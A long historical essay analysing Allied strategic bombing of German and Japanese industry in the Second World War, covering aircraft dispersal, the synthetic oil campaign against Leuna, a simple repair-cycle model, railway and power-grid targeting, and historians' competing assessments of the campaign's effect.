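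Much of the labor in the industry was forced. By October 1944, foreigners made up 36 percent of the aircraft workforce, and prisoners of war and Jews another 12 percent. Some of the foreigners had volunteered, but Germany had coerced many others. An SS organization was responsible for preparing underground sites. Concentration camp prisoners dug and worked in the tunnels at Nordhausen, and thousands died. The Aircraft Division discussed forced labor mainly as a cause of low efficiency and left these deaths, the worst result of moving production underground, out of its accounts.

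### Japan's later and hastier dispersal

Dispersal went much worse in Japan. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), bomb damage and dispersal together cut capacity by 75 percent at aircraft engine plants and 60 percent at airframe plants. The Survey did not separate the two causes. In July 1945, engine production was at 25 percent of its 1944 peak and airframe production at 40 percent. The Allies aimed about 14,000 tons of bombs at Japanese aircraft factories, compared with the roughly 90,000 tons they dropped on Germany's aircraft industry. But fire raids on Japanese cities also destroyed many small suppliers.

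The Japanese had little idle capacity to make up for production lost during a move. Their forces needed aircraft so urgently that factories could not stop to move until the raids forced them to. By then it was too late to prepare properly, and the new sites lacked finished tunnels, roads, rail spurs and power connections. Bombers also destroyed many plants before the moves were complete. The Survey judged that the continuing effects of dispersal were the main limit on airframe production in July 1945.

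Dispersal was only one cause of the collapse. Engine output had started to fall in mid-1944, before the heavy raids, because the Allied blockade had cut off metals needed for special steels. If Japan had built more airframes, it would soon have run out of aluminum.

The choice of targets may also have mattered. The Americans began with engine plants in Japan, whereas in Germany they had mostly bombed airframe plants. Speer told interrogators that Germany would have been "finished" if the Allies had attacked its few large engine factories first, and the Aircraft Division agreed that engines deserved more attention. The chairman of the German committee for aircraft engines thought destroying the engine industry would have stopped aircraft production, but that the usual 500-pound bombs were too light to do it. He had reported in September 1944 that bombs had destroyed only about 5 percent of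 the industry's machine tools.

### The 18,000 missing aircraft

The Survey's divisions worked separately, and ibiblio's *United States Strategic Bombing Survey Reports* lists the summary report under the chairman's office and the aircraft study under the Aircraft Division. The summary report stresses how fast the Germans recovered. The Aircraft Division agreed that they had recovered, but estimated that bombing had deprived them of about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, including about 14,000 fighters. The Germans reported building 53,000 aircraft in that period, so the estimated loss was about a quarter of what they would otherwise have built.

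These findings are compatible, since production can double and still fall short of what it would have been without the bombing, but that shortfall is hard to estimate. The Aircraft Division started from the official German production programs, which gave monthly targets for each type of aircraft. It joined segments of successive programs into a single line of planned output, subtracted actual output, and attributed the difference to the direct or indirect effects of bombing. The division considered the planned output realistic, and Frydag told its investigators that the industry could have met the targets without the bombing.

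How far German aircraft production fell short of plan depends heavily on which program it is compared with. Germany built 4,007 aircraft in July 1944, which was 1,397 fewer than the October 1943 program called for and 804 fewer than the December 1943 program, in which Hitler had cut the planned number of fighters. But it was only 161 fewer than the program officials issued in mid-July 1944.

The figure of 18,000 is probably too high. The gap between plans and production was widest after the summer of 1944, when officials were issuing programs that the Aircraft Division itself called "fantasy". Frydag, who had helped run the industry, had an obvious interest in blaming its failures on the bombing. The estimate also covers the indirect effects of bombing railways and cities, so it does not measure what the raids on aircraft plants achieved.

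A more basic problem with the estimate is that Germany planned to build so many fighters largely because the Allies were bombing it. Without the bombing, the Luftwaffe would probably have asked for fewer. The estimate therefore shows how far Germany fell short of its emergency targets, not how many more aircraft it would have had if it had not been bombed.

The division attributed about half of the loss to the destruction of airframe plants and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. It thought the loss would probably have been as large or larger without dispersal. By this estimate, dispersal reduced German output by about 9,000 aircraft but prevented at least as large a loss from bombing. For an industry with no spare capacity or parts in reserve, as in Japan, the balance between aircraft lost and saved could easily be worse.

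The division judged that the raids of early 1944 had failed to cripple the industry but had still been worthwhile, because they destroyed hundreds of aircraft that might have opposed the Normandy landings. Higher production in September came too late to make up for that loss.

### Why the Luftwaffe declined as production rose

German factories produced more fighters in 1944 than ever before, but the Luftwaffe was no longer a serious threat to Allied control of the air. German generals told the Survey that on the day of the Normandy landings they had only 80 operational aircraft in France to oppose the invasion.

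The main reason was the fighting that accompanied the raids once the American escorts had orders to seek out German fighters. The Allies claimed to have destroyed 1,115 German fighters in January 1944, 1,118 in February and 1,217 in March. Such claims tended to be too high, and even these figures were lower than the average monthly output of single-engine fighters in the first half of the year, so the factories could largely replace the aircraft.

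Dispersed factories could not replace the experienced pilots who died in their aircraft. *Strategy for Defeat* (Murray, 1983) dates the attrition of the German day fighter force to the American raids of 1943 and argues that it became severe enough in 1944 to destroy the force. German fighter pilots could not stop flying after a fixed number of missions, so the most experienced remained at risk. As they died, their units lost cohesion and fighting strength, and fuel shortages later cut their replacements' training short.

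The Survey never fully explained where the new aircraft went. Only a minority appeared in combat. Some may have been lost on the way to their units or destroyed on airfields, and others may have been grounded by a lack of fuel or pilots. Saur's neglect of spare parts may also have contributed. Frydag said he had repeatedly asked why the industry should make such efforts when the number of aircraft in operation seemed to stay the same.

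The raids on aircraft plants did much of their damage by drawing German fighters into combat. The Luftwaffe had to defend the factories, and American escorts could attack its fighters whenever they came up to do so.

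## Why repeated attacks on synthetic oil plants worked

By May 1944 German fighters could no longer keep escorted bombers away from Germany's industries, and the Allies turned to bombing oil targets. Germany had little crude oil and made most of its fuel from coal. The Bergius process, which combines coal with hydrogen at high pressure, produced gasoline good enough for aircraft. The Fischer-Tropsch process, which turns coal into gas and then into liquid fuel, produced mainly diesel and lubricating oil. According to *The Combined Bomber Offensive's Destruction of Germany's Refined-Fuels Industry* (Parramore, 2012), Germany expected to produce about seven million tons of refined fuel in 1944, about 70 percent of it synthetic.

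### Why fuel was harder to replace than bearings

Germany could not absorb a loss of fuel as easily as it had absorbed a loss of bearings. A bearing stays in its machine until it wears out, but an army burns fuel whenever it moves or trains and has to keep replacing it. Although the Germans converted some vehicles to inferior fuels, aircraft engines had no substitute for gasoline. Germany had worried about its fuel stocks for years, and had rationed fuel from late 1940 to the spring of 1941 to save enough for the invasion of the Soviet Union.

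Only a few plants made the most important fuel. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that all of Germany's aviation gasoline came from 13 synthetic plants and, in small amounts, three new ones. Leuna, the largest, employed about 33,000 people, according to *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), a web page that appears to reproduce the report of the Survey's Oil Division. Leuna could use 180,000 gallons of water a minute, and its units drew gas, steam and power from shared networks, so its managers could not move one workshop to an old textile mill and keep producing, as aircraft firms had done.

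Synthetic oil plants were easier to disable than ordinary refineries. Speer (1945), in *Other Industries*, told interrogators that refineries used a fairly primitive process and could keep working despite attacks. *The Strategic Bomber Strikes Ahead*, in the US official history The Army Air Forces in World War II, also describes synthetic plants as the easier targets, because a little damage to their complicated machinery could shut them down. They were also larger and usually stood outside cities, so they showed up better on radar.

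### The campaign against oil

Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, wanted to attack oil in the spring of 1944. Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander of the invasion, wanted the bombers to hit railways first so that the Germans could not rush reinforcements to Normandy. At a meeting on March 25, according to the hobby magazine Info Eduard, the American general Frederick Anderson admitted that attacks on oil might have no appreciable effect in the first stages of the invasion, but predicted a decisive effect within about six months. Both predictions were largely correct, and Eisenhower's choice was reasonable because his main concern was the first few weeks.

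Spaatz won permission for two days of attacks by arguing that the Luftwaffe would send up fighters to defend oil plants, which it no longer did for railways. A force of 649 bombers struck five synthetic plants on May 12, and another 410 struck seven on May 28. The sustained campaign began in June, after the Normandy landings. That month the Allies dropped 20,000 tons of bombs on oil installations, compared with 12,000 tons in the whole campaign against ball bearings.

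The synthetic plants produced an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks, but only 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Their output of aviation gasoline fell from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September.

Production of other fuels fell less. Parramore puts total production of refined fuel in August at 345,000 tons, about 43 percent of the April figure. Between March 1944 and January 1945, Germany's monthly diesel production fell from 100,000 tons to 64,000, while its aviation gasoline production fell from 181,000 tons to 11,000. The campaign therefore hurt the air force much more than it hurt anything that ran on diesel.

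Germany's aviation gasoline came from the synthetic plants, and production had collapsed months before the Soviets captured the first working plant in January 1945. This is evidence against Robert Pape and John Mosier's argument that Germany ran out of oil because Allied troops captured its oil fields, above all those around Ploesti in Romania, which the Soviets occupied in August 1944. The evidence from Ploesti itself is weaker. Parramore says bombing had already cut output there from 186,000 tons a month to 81,000 in May and had stopped it by the time Soviet troops arrived, but the Survey found only that bombing and the mining of the Danube had "materially reduced" Romanian deliveries. The capture of Ploesti still mattered, because without it the bombers would have had to keep attacking to prevent output from recovering.

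### The struggle over Leuna

The Allies attacked the Leuna plant 22 times between May 12, 1944, and early April 1945. They flew 6,552 bomber sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs. Over that period the plant's output averaged 9 percent of capacity.

The first attack stopped production at Leuna, and several thousand workers had the plant partly running again in about 10 days. Bombers returned on May 28, and the plant restarted on June 3. The Allies then didn't bomb it for more than a month while they supported the invasion, and output climbed to 75 percent of capacity. An attack on July 7 stopped the plant for two days, and output was back up to 53 percent by July 19. The plant stopped again on July 20, restarted three days later, and was at 35 percent when the heaviest raids so far hit it on July 28 and 29. Those raids and five more kept it shut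 until October 14.

Only about a tenth of the bombs fell inside the Leuna plant, but whenever more than a ton did, production stopped completely. This was because the whole plant relied on shared steam, water and power networks. Leuna could keep working after losing several of its 65 gas generators or 139 gas converters, but none of them could run without these utilities. The first raid alone caused more than 100 major breaks in steam lines, more than 50 in water lines and about 100 in power cables. Workers could repair all of these with materials they had. The Oil Division concluded that the bombs had stopped production mainly by using up working hours, and had destroyed little equipment. Using German, American and British archives, Kelly (2023) similarly concludes in *The United States Army Air Force Bombing Campaign* that the raids eventually overwhelmed the workforce's ability to repair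 the utilities but did no serious damage to the core equipment.

A raid could reduce production even when almost all the bombs missed the plant. On November 2 the Americans dropped 1,324 tons of bombs, of which about one ton hit the plant, and output fell from 20 percent of capacity to 10 percent because the outside electricity supply had failed. Six days later they dropped 498 tons and missed entirely, and production continued to rise.

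Repairs took much longer as the campaign went on. The damage log for Leuna includes estimates of the plant's recovery time after many of the raids.

| Attack | Tons of bombs exploding in the plant | Estimated time to regain 70 percent of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| May 28, 1944 | 41 | 22 days |
| July 20 | 87 | 14 days |
| July 28–29 | 291 | 4 to 5 months |
| August 24 | 75 | 6 months |
| January 14, 1945 | 260 | 9 months |

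More explosive went off inside Leuna on July 28 and 29 than in the four earlier attacks combined, and this time it damaged boilers, generators and coal conveyors as well as pipes. After that, even moderate raids added to a long list of unfinished repairs. Early estimates of recovery time were also somewhat optimistic. After the May 28 attack, the plant was expected to reach half capacity in 15 days, but on the fourteenth day output was at 22 percent.

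### A simple model of repair

A short calculation shows why the timing of attacks mattered so much. It is an illustration with round numbers, and it would apply equally to any other installation that its owner can repair. Suppose that each attack stops output for *d* days, that output then recovers by *r* percent of capacity per day, and that attacks come every *T* days. Just before the next attack, output has climbed to *r*(*T* − *d*). Total output over the cycle is the area of a triangle with that height and a base of *T* − *d* days, so the average is:

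average output = *r*(*T* − *d*)² ÷ 2*T*

The formula holds only if each attack comes before the plant has fully recovered. After July 7, Leuna was down for two days and then regained about 5 percent of capacity a day, which suggests *d* = 2 and *r* = 5. The 22 attacks came about every 15 days on average, so *T* = 15. With these values, the plant climbs to 65 percent of capacity before each new attack and averages about 28 percent.

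| Days between attacks | Average output if repair restores 5 percent a day | Average output if repair restores 1 percent a day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9% | 2% |
| 15 | 28% | 6% |
| 30 | 60% (recovery complete after 22 days) | 13% |
| 60 | 80% (recovery complete after 22 days) | 28% |

Halving the interval between attacks from 30 days to 15 cuts a plant's average output by more than half, because the plant loses the last days of each cycle, when it produces the most. Slower repair has the same effect as more frequent attacks. A plant that regains 1 percent of its capacity a day and is attacked every 60 days does as badly as one that regains 5 percent a day and is attacked every 15.

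Leuna averaged 9 percent, about a third of what the model gives for fast repair, because *r* fell, which the model leaves out. To average 9 percent with an attack every 15 days, the plant would have had to regain only about 1.6 percent a day, and the estimates made from late July onward imply an even slower recovery. Uneven timing cannot explain the shortfall, because it helps the defender. Alternating gaps of 10 and 20 days would raise the model's average from 28 percent to 32, since the plant gains more from the long gap than it loses from the short one. Several raids also did almost no damage, which should have raised Leuna's average too.

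In the model, a raid also achieves much less if the plant is already shut down than if it has just restarted. Leuna was producing nothing when the Allies attacked it on September 11, and according to the log, that raid did not delay the existing repair plan. The raid of September 13 added four weeks to the repairs, and the raid of September 28 added one.

### The repair force and the underground plants

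Speer put Edmund Geilenberg, who had run munitions production, in charge of repairs and gave him priority for workers and materials. Geilenberg had 150,000 workers by September 1 and 350,000 by late fall, most of them foreign forced laborers. He also took skilled men from locomotive and tank factories, so the attacks on oil also hurt those industries.

His teams usually had a damaged plant back in full production within six to eight weeks, and the Allies put it out of action again two or three weeks later. The Survey recorded a bitter saying among repair workers that they finished rebuilding today and "tomorrow the bombers will come again." A plant on that schedule would run between a fifth and a third of the time.

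Geilenberg was also supposed to build smaller, hidden plants and move production underground. Some of the new sites confused Allied intelligence officers. But according to *The Climax of Strategic Operations*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II, repair crews kept taking equipment meant for the underground plants to patch the ones above ground, and by January 1945 the Allies could see that the program was far behind schedule. The underground plants were still unfinished when the war ended. The Germans needed fuel immediately, so frequent attacks forced them to keep repairing exposed plants at the expense of safer production later.

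### How the shortage reached the forces

Consumption exceeded production from May 1944, and stocks were almost gone within six months. The effects began much sooner because commanders started rationing fuel before it ran out. A German message that the Allies decrypted on June 5, less than four weeks after the first attack, showed that the Luftwaffe was already drawing on its strategic reserve.

The fuel shortage disrupted training early. On July 10 the Luftwaffe stopped training bomber crews except to replace losses. In August it cut the time for running in new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour and further shortened pilot training. By the end of the war it was sending pilots into combat with 40 to 45 hours of flying time. Cutting training saves fuel at once but produces worse pilots months later, so the shortage kept weakening the Luftwaffe even in weeks when fuel production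 recovered.

Fuel shortages reduced the mobility of German ground forces through the summer, though combat losses and damaged railways also contributed. When the Germans attacked in the Ardennes on December 16, they did not have enough fuel and counted on capturing Allied stocks. They failed to capture them, and many tank units ran out of fuel. The Survey also reports that Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks without gasoline near the Baranov bridgehead on the Vistula in February and March 1945. Soviet armies had broken out of that bridgehead in January, so some of these details may be wrong. Fritz Böhme, a naval officer questioned in July 1945, had 100 assault boats on Lake Maggiore in the last months of the war but no gasoline to move them to the sea.

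### Nitrogen, explosives and rubber

The attacks on oil also did great damage to Germany's production of synthetic nitrogen and methanol, both needed for explosives, though the planners had not been aiming for this. Germany made these chemicals with much of the same equipment as synthetic fuel, often at the same sites. Leuna alone made about a third of the country's synthetic nitrogen. National output of synthetic nitrogen fell from about 75,000 tons a month in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year.

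In the 1943–44 crop year, farming received 54 percent of Germany's nitrogen, as fertilizer. That share implies that other users had been taking about 34,500 tons a month. The government could therefore lose more than half of production and still supply explosives factories if it gave farmers nothing, which it eventually did. But even then, 20,000 tons was too little. Explosives factories filled shells partly with rock salt, and the army ran short of ammunition on every front. Anti-aircraft crews had orders to fire only when bombers were attacking the site they protected and they were sure of a hit. A few weeks before the war ended, Speer decided that it was lost and gave nitrogen back to the farmers for the next harvest.

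Synthetic rubber production also fell. The Allies had not attacked Schkopau, the largest plant, but it stopped because it depended on hydrogen from Leuna. By the end of 1944 Germany was making 2,000 tons of synthetic rubber a month, about a sixth of the wartime peak. The Survey found no sign that the drop had limited the army before the war ended, probably because tires already in use and existing stocks lasted long enough.

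### Plants that the bombers left alone

The rubber plant at Hüls recovered fully after a heavy raid that was not repeated. On June 22, 1943, American bombers hit it with 89 tons of explosive, nearly as much as the 95 tons that hit Leuna in its first raid. Hüls shut for a month, regained 72 percent of capacity in about three and a half months, and was back in full production after about seven. It lost roughly three months' output, while Leuna, which was attacked repeatedly, lost about ten months' output in eleven months. It also helped that Hüls was built from many parallel units and that the bombs did little harm to its main equipment. The plant ran well until the summer of 1944, when raids on two oil plants cut off most of its gas.

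By contrast, a single raid on August 6, 1944, put the Opel truck plant at Brandenburg completely out of action, and it never recovered. Opel was one of three plants that made most of Germany's trucks. Attacks in September and October eliminated the second, Daimler-Benz, and the third, Ford at Cologne, lost its power and its component suppliers. By December, truck production was about 35 percent of its average for the first half of the year.

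The Survey's summary does not explain why Opel never resumed production while Leuna kept restarting. Timing was probably a large part of the reason. Germany surrendered nine months after the Opel raid, and for most of that time the best repair crews were working on oil plants and the railways were failing. Hüls, hit in 1943, had seven months to recover and far less competition for labor. If so, Opel's case is weak evidence that a single raid can permanently destroy a factory, and better evidence that recovery depends on how much the owner wants the plant back and what else needs repair at the time. The Survey concluded that no single attack had permanently stopped an indispensable industry.

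### What let the bombers return

The Allies could keep attacking the oil plants because they could sustain the losses. On June 20, 1944, the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, sent 1,361 heavy bombers against oil targets and lost 48, or 3.5 percent, on a day when German fighters fought unusually well. Four such raids without replacements would leave 87 percent of the force, compared with little more than a quarter at the Schweinfurt loss rate of October 1943. By the end of June, the Americans and British had about 4,400 heavy bombers ready for operations, enough to both support the armies and attack oil targets.

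The Allies also needed to know when a plant was about to restart. In London, the Joint Oil Targets Committee brought together American air staff, the British Air Ministry and the Ministry of Economic Warfare to track the damage and recommend targets. *BDA* (Ehlers, 2005), a history of bomb damage assessment, argues that photographs and the experts who read them were crucial to choosing the right plants. The results were far better than for aircraft factories. In June, Allied analysts estimated that Germany had lost about half its oil production, and captured records later showed that the estimate was close.

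Oil plants were probably easier to watch because there were few of them and the Allies knew where they were. A large chemical plant also needs boilers to run, so smoke was a visible sign of activity. One reconnaissance photograph in the IBCC Digital Archive's *Leuna synthetic oil plant* shows smoking chimneys, and according to the caption, the plant was partly in operation when the RAF bombed it in January 1945.

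When attacks slackened, production rose. Clouds covered Germany for much of the autumn, and bombers that aimed by radar often missed. On such missions in January, the Eighth Air Force's typical error was about two miles. Total output of refined fuel recovered from 281,000 tons in September to 337,000 in November. The synthetic plant at Blechhammer in Silesia had its best month of the war in November, with 16,500 tons, before bombing cut its output to 3,000 in December. The Ardennes battle then drew most of the heavy bombers away for a month. Allied commanders feared that the oil plants were recovering dangerously. According to a British intelligence estimate reproduced by History Commons, eleven synthetic plants in central and eastern Germany would supply 42 percent of the country's oil if nobody bombed them again. The bombers returned to the largest of those plants in the middle of January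 and had crippled them by the end of the month.

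## Electric power and railways as targets

Ball bearings, aircraft and fuel are products, which a country can stockpile, import or use more sparingly. Railways and power stations provide services that nearly every factory uses all the time, so losing either service hurts thousands of factories at once. The loss also undermines the measures that rescued Germany's other industries. Officials needed working trains to send bearings to firms that were running short, or replacement tail assemblies to Focke-Wulf.

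Power and railway networks can absorb some damage because their operators can ration service so that the least important users lose it first, and can often route power or traffic around a break. Allied planners disagreed for years about how much damage Germany's networks could absorb. They eventually bombed the railways very heavily but never made the power stations a target system.

### The transport campaign

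Germany entered the war with more railway lines and yards than it needed, partly because it had built them with war in mind. The transport minister regarded the system as "crisis proof", according to *NATO Inland Transport as a Potential Rear-Area Target System* (Dews 1980), which summarizes the Survey's detailed findings on transport. Rivers and canals carried 21 to 26 percent of freight, and trucks less than 3 percent.

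Part of the case for bombing railways came from Italy, where the British scientist Solly Zuckerman inspected the results of air attacks. He recalled in *The New York Review of Books* that bombing six railway centers between Naples and Palermo had virtually paralyzed the network before the Allies landed in Sicily. Zuckerman had worked for Arthur Tedder, who became Eisenhower's deputy. In *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*, Mierzejewski (2017) credits Tedder with building the agreement in late 1944 that led the Allies to cut German industry off from its coal.

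The waterways failed first. On September 23, 1944, bombs breached the Dortmund-Ems canal, the main water route north from the Ruhr, Germany's largest coal and steel district. Through traffic stopped for four weeks. Bombers then returned every three or four weeks, about when crews finished each repair, so the canal hardly reopened. Traffic through the locks at Münster fell by nearly 90 percent over five months. On October 14, a bomb happened to set off a demolition charge that the Germans had placed on a Rhine bridge at Cologne, and the wreckage was still in the channel when American troops arrived five months later.

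The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no serious decline in rail service before September 1944. In the week ending August 19, German railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars. The figure fell to 700,000 in the last week of October, 550,000 in the week before Christmas and 214,000 in the week ending March 3, 1945, after which nobody kept useful statistics. The last figure exaggerates the effect of the bombing, because by then Soviet troops had overrun Upper Silesia, one of Germany's two great coal districts. But loadings had fallen by almost 40 percent before then.

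Coal made up about 40 percent of rail traffic. The railway division that handled most of the Ruhr's coal supplied 21,400 coal cars a day at the start of 1944, 12,000 after the September raids and 9,000 in January 1945. In February the Allies cut the Ruhr off almost completely. The coal shortage made the transport problem worse, because the locomotives burned coal too. Railway officials confiscated coal from customers' shipments, but the railway's stocks still fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. By March, locomotives in parts of southern Germany stood idle for lack of fuel.

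Factories began to miss deliveries of parts before they ran out of coal. A complete train of coal or troops could usually pass through a marshalling yard within a day of a bombing, because crews needed to reopen only one line. Machine parts and other small consignments traveled in mixed trains, which workers had to break up and sort in the yards. One German official estimated that 93 percent of delayed trains were mixed trains. *Air Power's Missed Opportunity* (McMorrow, 2018) argues that German industry had made itself more vulnerable to such delays. To free floor space for production, factories had stopped keeping large stocks of parts and relied on scheduled deliveries, while dispersing production had lengthened the journeys.

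Total output nevertheless held up well through November, and tank production reached its wartime peak in December. Then production fell in nearly every industry, week after week, until the end of the war. The Survey called the attack on transport "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy" because it reduced war production of every kind and made it hard to get finished weapons to the front. On March 15 Speer told Hitler that the economy would inevitably collapse within four to eight weeks.

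Rail delays hit the German army later than the factories because army trains had absolute priority. Even so, moving a tank division from the Eastern Front to the west took 10 days in early 1944 and 20 to 30 days by October. Slow trains delayed the assembly of tank divisions for the Ardennes offensive by about two weeks. Couriers rode with tank shipments so that they could get off and report a train's location when it got stuck.

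McMorrow thinks the Allies should have given German transport a higher priority, and points out that they ranked it lower as Germany came to depend on it more. An earlier campaign would probably not have worked as well. Dews attributes the success of the railway attacks more to "brute force" than to skillful choice of targets, and the Allies did not have that force in 1943. Many of the smaller bombers that cut railway lines in western Germany also needed airfields in France, which the Allies did not hold before the invasion. Speer considered transport a poor target because it took so many attacks and the victim could eventually find other routes.

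### Steel mills without power, gas or trains

The RAF bombed the Ruhr's steelmakers on a limited scale in 1943. Their output fell by about a tenth, and the RAF stopped because it did not think the results justified the effort. In the second half of 1944 it bombed the Ruhr's cities and railways far more heavily, and steel production in the district fell by 80 percent between June and the end of the year.

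The Survey inspected the steel mills and found damage to some furnaces and rolling mills, but concluded that the attacks had reduced production mainly by damaging the plants' transport and their supply of electricity, gas and water. A mill with intact furnaces still needs gas to heat them and trains to bring ore. Speer also said the destruction of the Ruhr's gas network caused serious and continuous losses.

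Steel production in Germany and the occupied countries fell from 2.57 million tons in July to one million in December. Lost territory accounted for 490,000 tons of the fall, a little under a third. The mills had no buffer against losing the services they relied on. The steel shortage was still not decisive before the war ended, because the mills' customers had large reserves. German firms habitually hoarded steel, and some industries still had generous stocks when the fighting stopped.

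### Why the Allies did not attack the power grid

About 80 percent of Germany's electricity came from coal, so the railways also had to keep most power stations supplied. Attacking the stations directly would have affected industry much faster than attacking the railways. Speer told interrogators that electricity and gas were the only goods that nobody could stockpile between the producer and the consumer. A factory with a stock of coal can keep working for weeks after the trains stop, but a power cut stops its machines at once, as it would a data center without backup generators.

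American planners put electricity at the top of their list of target industries in 1941. By March 1943 the Committee of Operations Analysts ranked it thirteenth, four places below general transportation, according to *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (Griffith, 1994). The committee, a group of civilians and officers, advised the head of the US Army Air Forces. It believed that the German grid could switch power quickly between regions and had 15 to 20 percent more capacity than it needed. It also noted that the Germans had achieved little by bombing British power stations. Griffith's study also covers later wars in which the United States did bomb power stations.

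The Enemy Objectives Unit, a group of target analysts at the US embassy in London, agreed about the grid. It added that Germany's power stations were too small and scattered to be good targets, since the 23 largest produced only 20 percent of the country's electricity.

The planners of 1941 had chosen electricity as a target partly for the effect on civilian morale, but the unit considered only direct military effects. It rejected electricity because attacks on it would not soon weaken German forces in the field. The objection was sensible and did not depend on how well the grid worked.

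The grid worked much less well than the analysts supposed. The Survey found that German power supplies had been precarious since the start of the war and that officials had secretly discussed their fear that the Allies would find out. The official who directed the grid from Berlin said that neighboring districts could exchange only about 10 percent of the larger one's capacity. If two neighbors each had 2 million kilowatts and one lost half, the other could make up only about a fifth of the loss. The American plan of 1942 was more accurate. Its power annex, in *Requirements for Air Ascendancy*, stated that planners must judge electricity by area, not by the national total.

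The Survey estimated that the five largest stations held 8 percent of Germany's generating capacity, the 45 largest almost 40 percent, and the 95 largest over half. The 23 largest would have held a little over a fifth on these figures, so the Enemy Objectives Unit was roughly right about how widely Germany had spread its generation, but it wrongly believed that the grid could make up for losses.

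Damaged stations would also have been slow to repair. No two were alike, and manufacturers often designed equipment for a particular plant, so there were no spares for the heavy machinery. The 1942 plan estimated that re-equipping a destroyed turbine hall would take 18 months to two years.

### Whether this was a missed chance

The Survey concluded that bombing power stations as soon as they were within range would have had "serious effects on Germany's war production." One German engineer said it would have ended the war two years sooner.

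Hansell, who had helped write the 1941 plan, later estimated that such a campaign would have required 35,000 to 48,000 tons of bombs and about 10,500 to 14,250 sorties. His estimate, in *The German Electric Power Complex as a Target System*, an appendix that revises figures from his 1972 book, assumes 65 targets. The tonnage was roughly a quarter to a third of what American heavy bombers dropped between the end of February and the middle of May 1944, so he thought the bombers could have wrecked the power system before the invasion and still attacked the aircraft and oil industries.

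Hansell was probably too optimistic about accuracy. His figures imply that about 15 percent of the bombs would have landed on the grounds of a typical power station, which covered roughly 23 acres. The Survey found that only 20 percent of bombs landed within a circle three times that area, which would put 6 or 7 percent on the power station if they fell evenly. The real gap is smaller, because the bombs did not fall quite evenly and Hansell was assuming daylight attacks in clear weather. Even so, the planners of 1942 had allowed about 360 sorties for each target, while Hansell allowed between 160 and 220.

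If the campaign had needed twice the force that Hansell calculated, it would have taken between half and two-thirds of the American tonnage in those weeks, just when Eisenhower wanted the bombers for the French railways. Hansell doubted that anyone would have authorized the campaign before the invasion, but he thought the bombers could certainly have carried it out in the summer, after the Allies broke out of Normandy.

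His estimate of repair times holds up better. It rests on the Survey's study of 25 bomb-damaged power stations, mostly hit in raids on nearby targets. The Germans never had to repair dozens of stations at once, and they might have surprised the Allies, as they had with machine tools for the bearing industry. But even if they had halved the time the 1942 plan allowed for turbines, a wrecked station would have been out of action for most of a year.

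The effect on war production is much harder to judge. The stations on Hansell's list held about two-thirds of the national grid's capacity. But large factories had their own generators, which made up 42 percent of German capacity in 1939, so destroying the stations would have removed only about 40 percent of the total. Speer cited an official estimate that losing 60 percent of all power production would bring down the entire network. If that estimate included the factory generators, Hansell's campaign would have fallen well short of the threshold.

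Germany could have rationed the power that was left. In November 1943 the authorities cut power by an amount equal to 8 percent of peak demand, and steel production fell by 20 percent and synthetic nitrogen by 12.5 percent, so heavy industry was evidently very sensitive to small cuts. But Griffith found no evidence that these losses reduced weapons output, since manufacturers could draw on stocks of both materials. Factories that worked only by day could also have added night shifts, which would have lowered peak demand by spreading the same work over more hours. The Survey's own economists thought the Germans had probably "overestimated the vulnerability of their power system."

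A concentrated attack on electricity would almost certainly have severely strained German war production. It is much less clear that it would have brought victory sooner, because the bombers would have had to neglect other targets. If they had neglected oil, the Allies would have given up a campaign that forced the Luftwaffe to ration fuel within weeks.

### Errors in both directions

Allied analysts wrongly believed that the German power grid had reserve capacity and that the railways had none. One early American assessment described German transport as "taxed to its maximum capacity", but within six months fuller studies indicated that about 30 percent of its traffic was not essential to the war. McMorrow attributes these errors partly to mirror-imaging, which means filling gaps in the evidence by assuming that the enemy's industry works like one's own.

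Much of the evidence, such as aerial photographs of craters in a marshalling yard, also did not show how much freight was still getting through. Allied assessments greatly underestimated how many railway lines the bombing had cut, and Dews reports that the Survey considered the air forces' damage maps "of no value" for this purpose. Some of the best evidence came from French railway records that the Allies captured in Paris in August 1944, which showed coal shipments and electricity production falling together. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, even in January 1945 the air commanders did not realize how much they had accomplished.

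The Germans knew more about their own economy than the Allies did, and had good reason to keep that information from them. When the New York Times reported that bombing had cut production in the Ruhr by half, Hitler ordered officials not to contradict the story, because he wanted the Allies to believe it.

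## How much the bombing achieved and how soon

German arms output tripled over most of the bombing campaign, but by early 1945 bombing had wrecked Germany's transport and almost ended its production of aviation fuel. Historians disagree widely about what the bombing achieved.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey called Allied air power "decisive" in western Europe. That verdict covered much more than attacks on industry, including control of the air over Normandy and the defeat of the U-boats. The German war economy was close to collapse, but Allied troops overran the German front before the full effects of the economic damage were felt there. The Survey thought that even if the front had not been overrun, the German armies would have had to stop fighting effectively within a few months.

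Galbraith, who directed the Survey's work on overall economic effects, was much harsher, calling the bombing of industry, transport and cities "gravely disappointing" in an essay for Outlook India. His examples were ball bearings and aircraft plants, where the evidence for his view is strongest. The Survey had concluded the opposite about transport.

The economic historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that bombing had its first real success in the spring and summer of 1943, when British raids on the Ruhr halted the growth of German arms production. Phillips O'Brien argues in *How the War Was Won* (2015) that historians have paid too much attention to weapons destroyed in battle. According to the economic historian Mark Harrison's review, *World War II* (2015), O'Brien also counts the weapons Germany never built because bombing disrupted supplies, and those it lost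 on the way to the front. The political scientist Robert Pape is more skeptical, arguing in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that attacks on industry matter only in long wars of attrition, when both sides have to keep replacing what they lose.

These writers mostly agree on what German factories produced, but they disagree about what to compare it with, whether weapons that never saw combat matter, and how to count the guns and aircraft that Germany kept at home to fight bombers. The effect on German aircraft looks very different depending on the measure. The Luftwaffe accepted two and a half times as many aircraft in 1944 as in 1942, yet the Survey's Aircraft Division thought bombing had kept Germany from building about a quarter of the aircraft it otherwise could have. Tooze notes that on the day of the Normandy landings, the Luftwaffe in the west flew only 275 sorties, while the Allies flew 14,000.

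### Output that never happened

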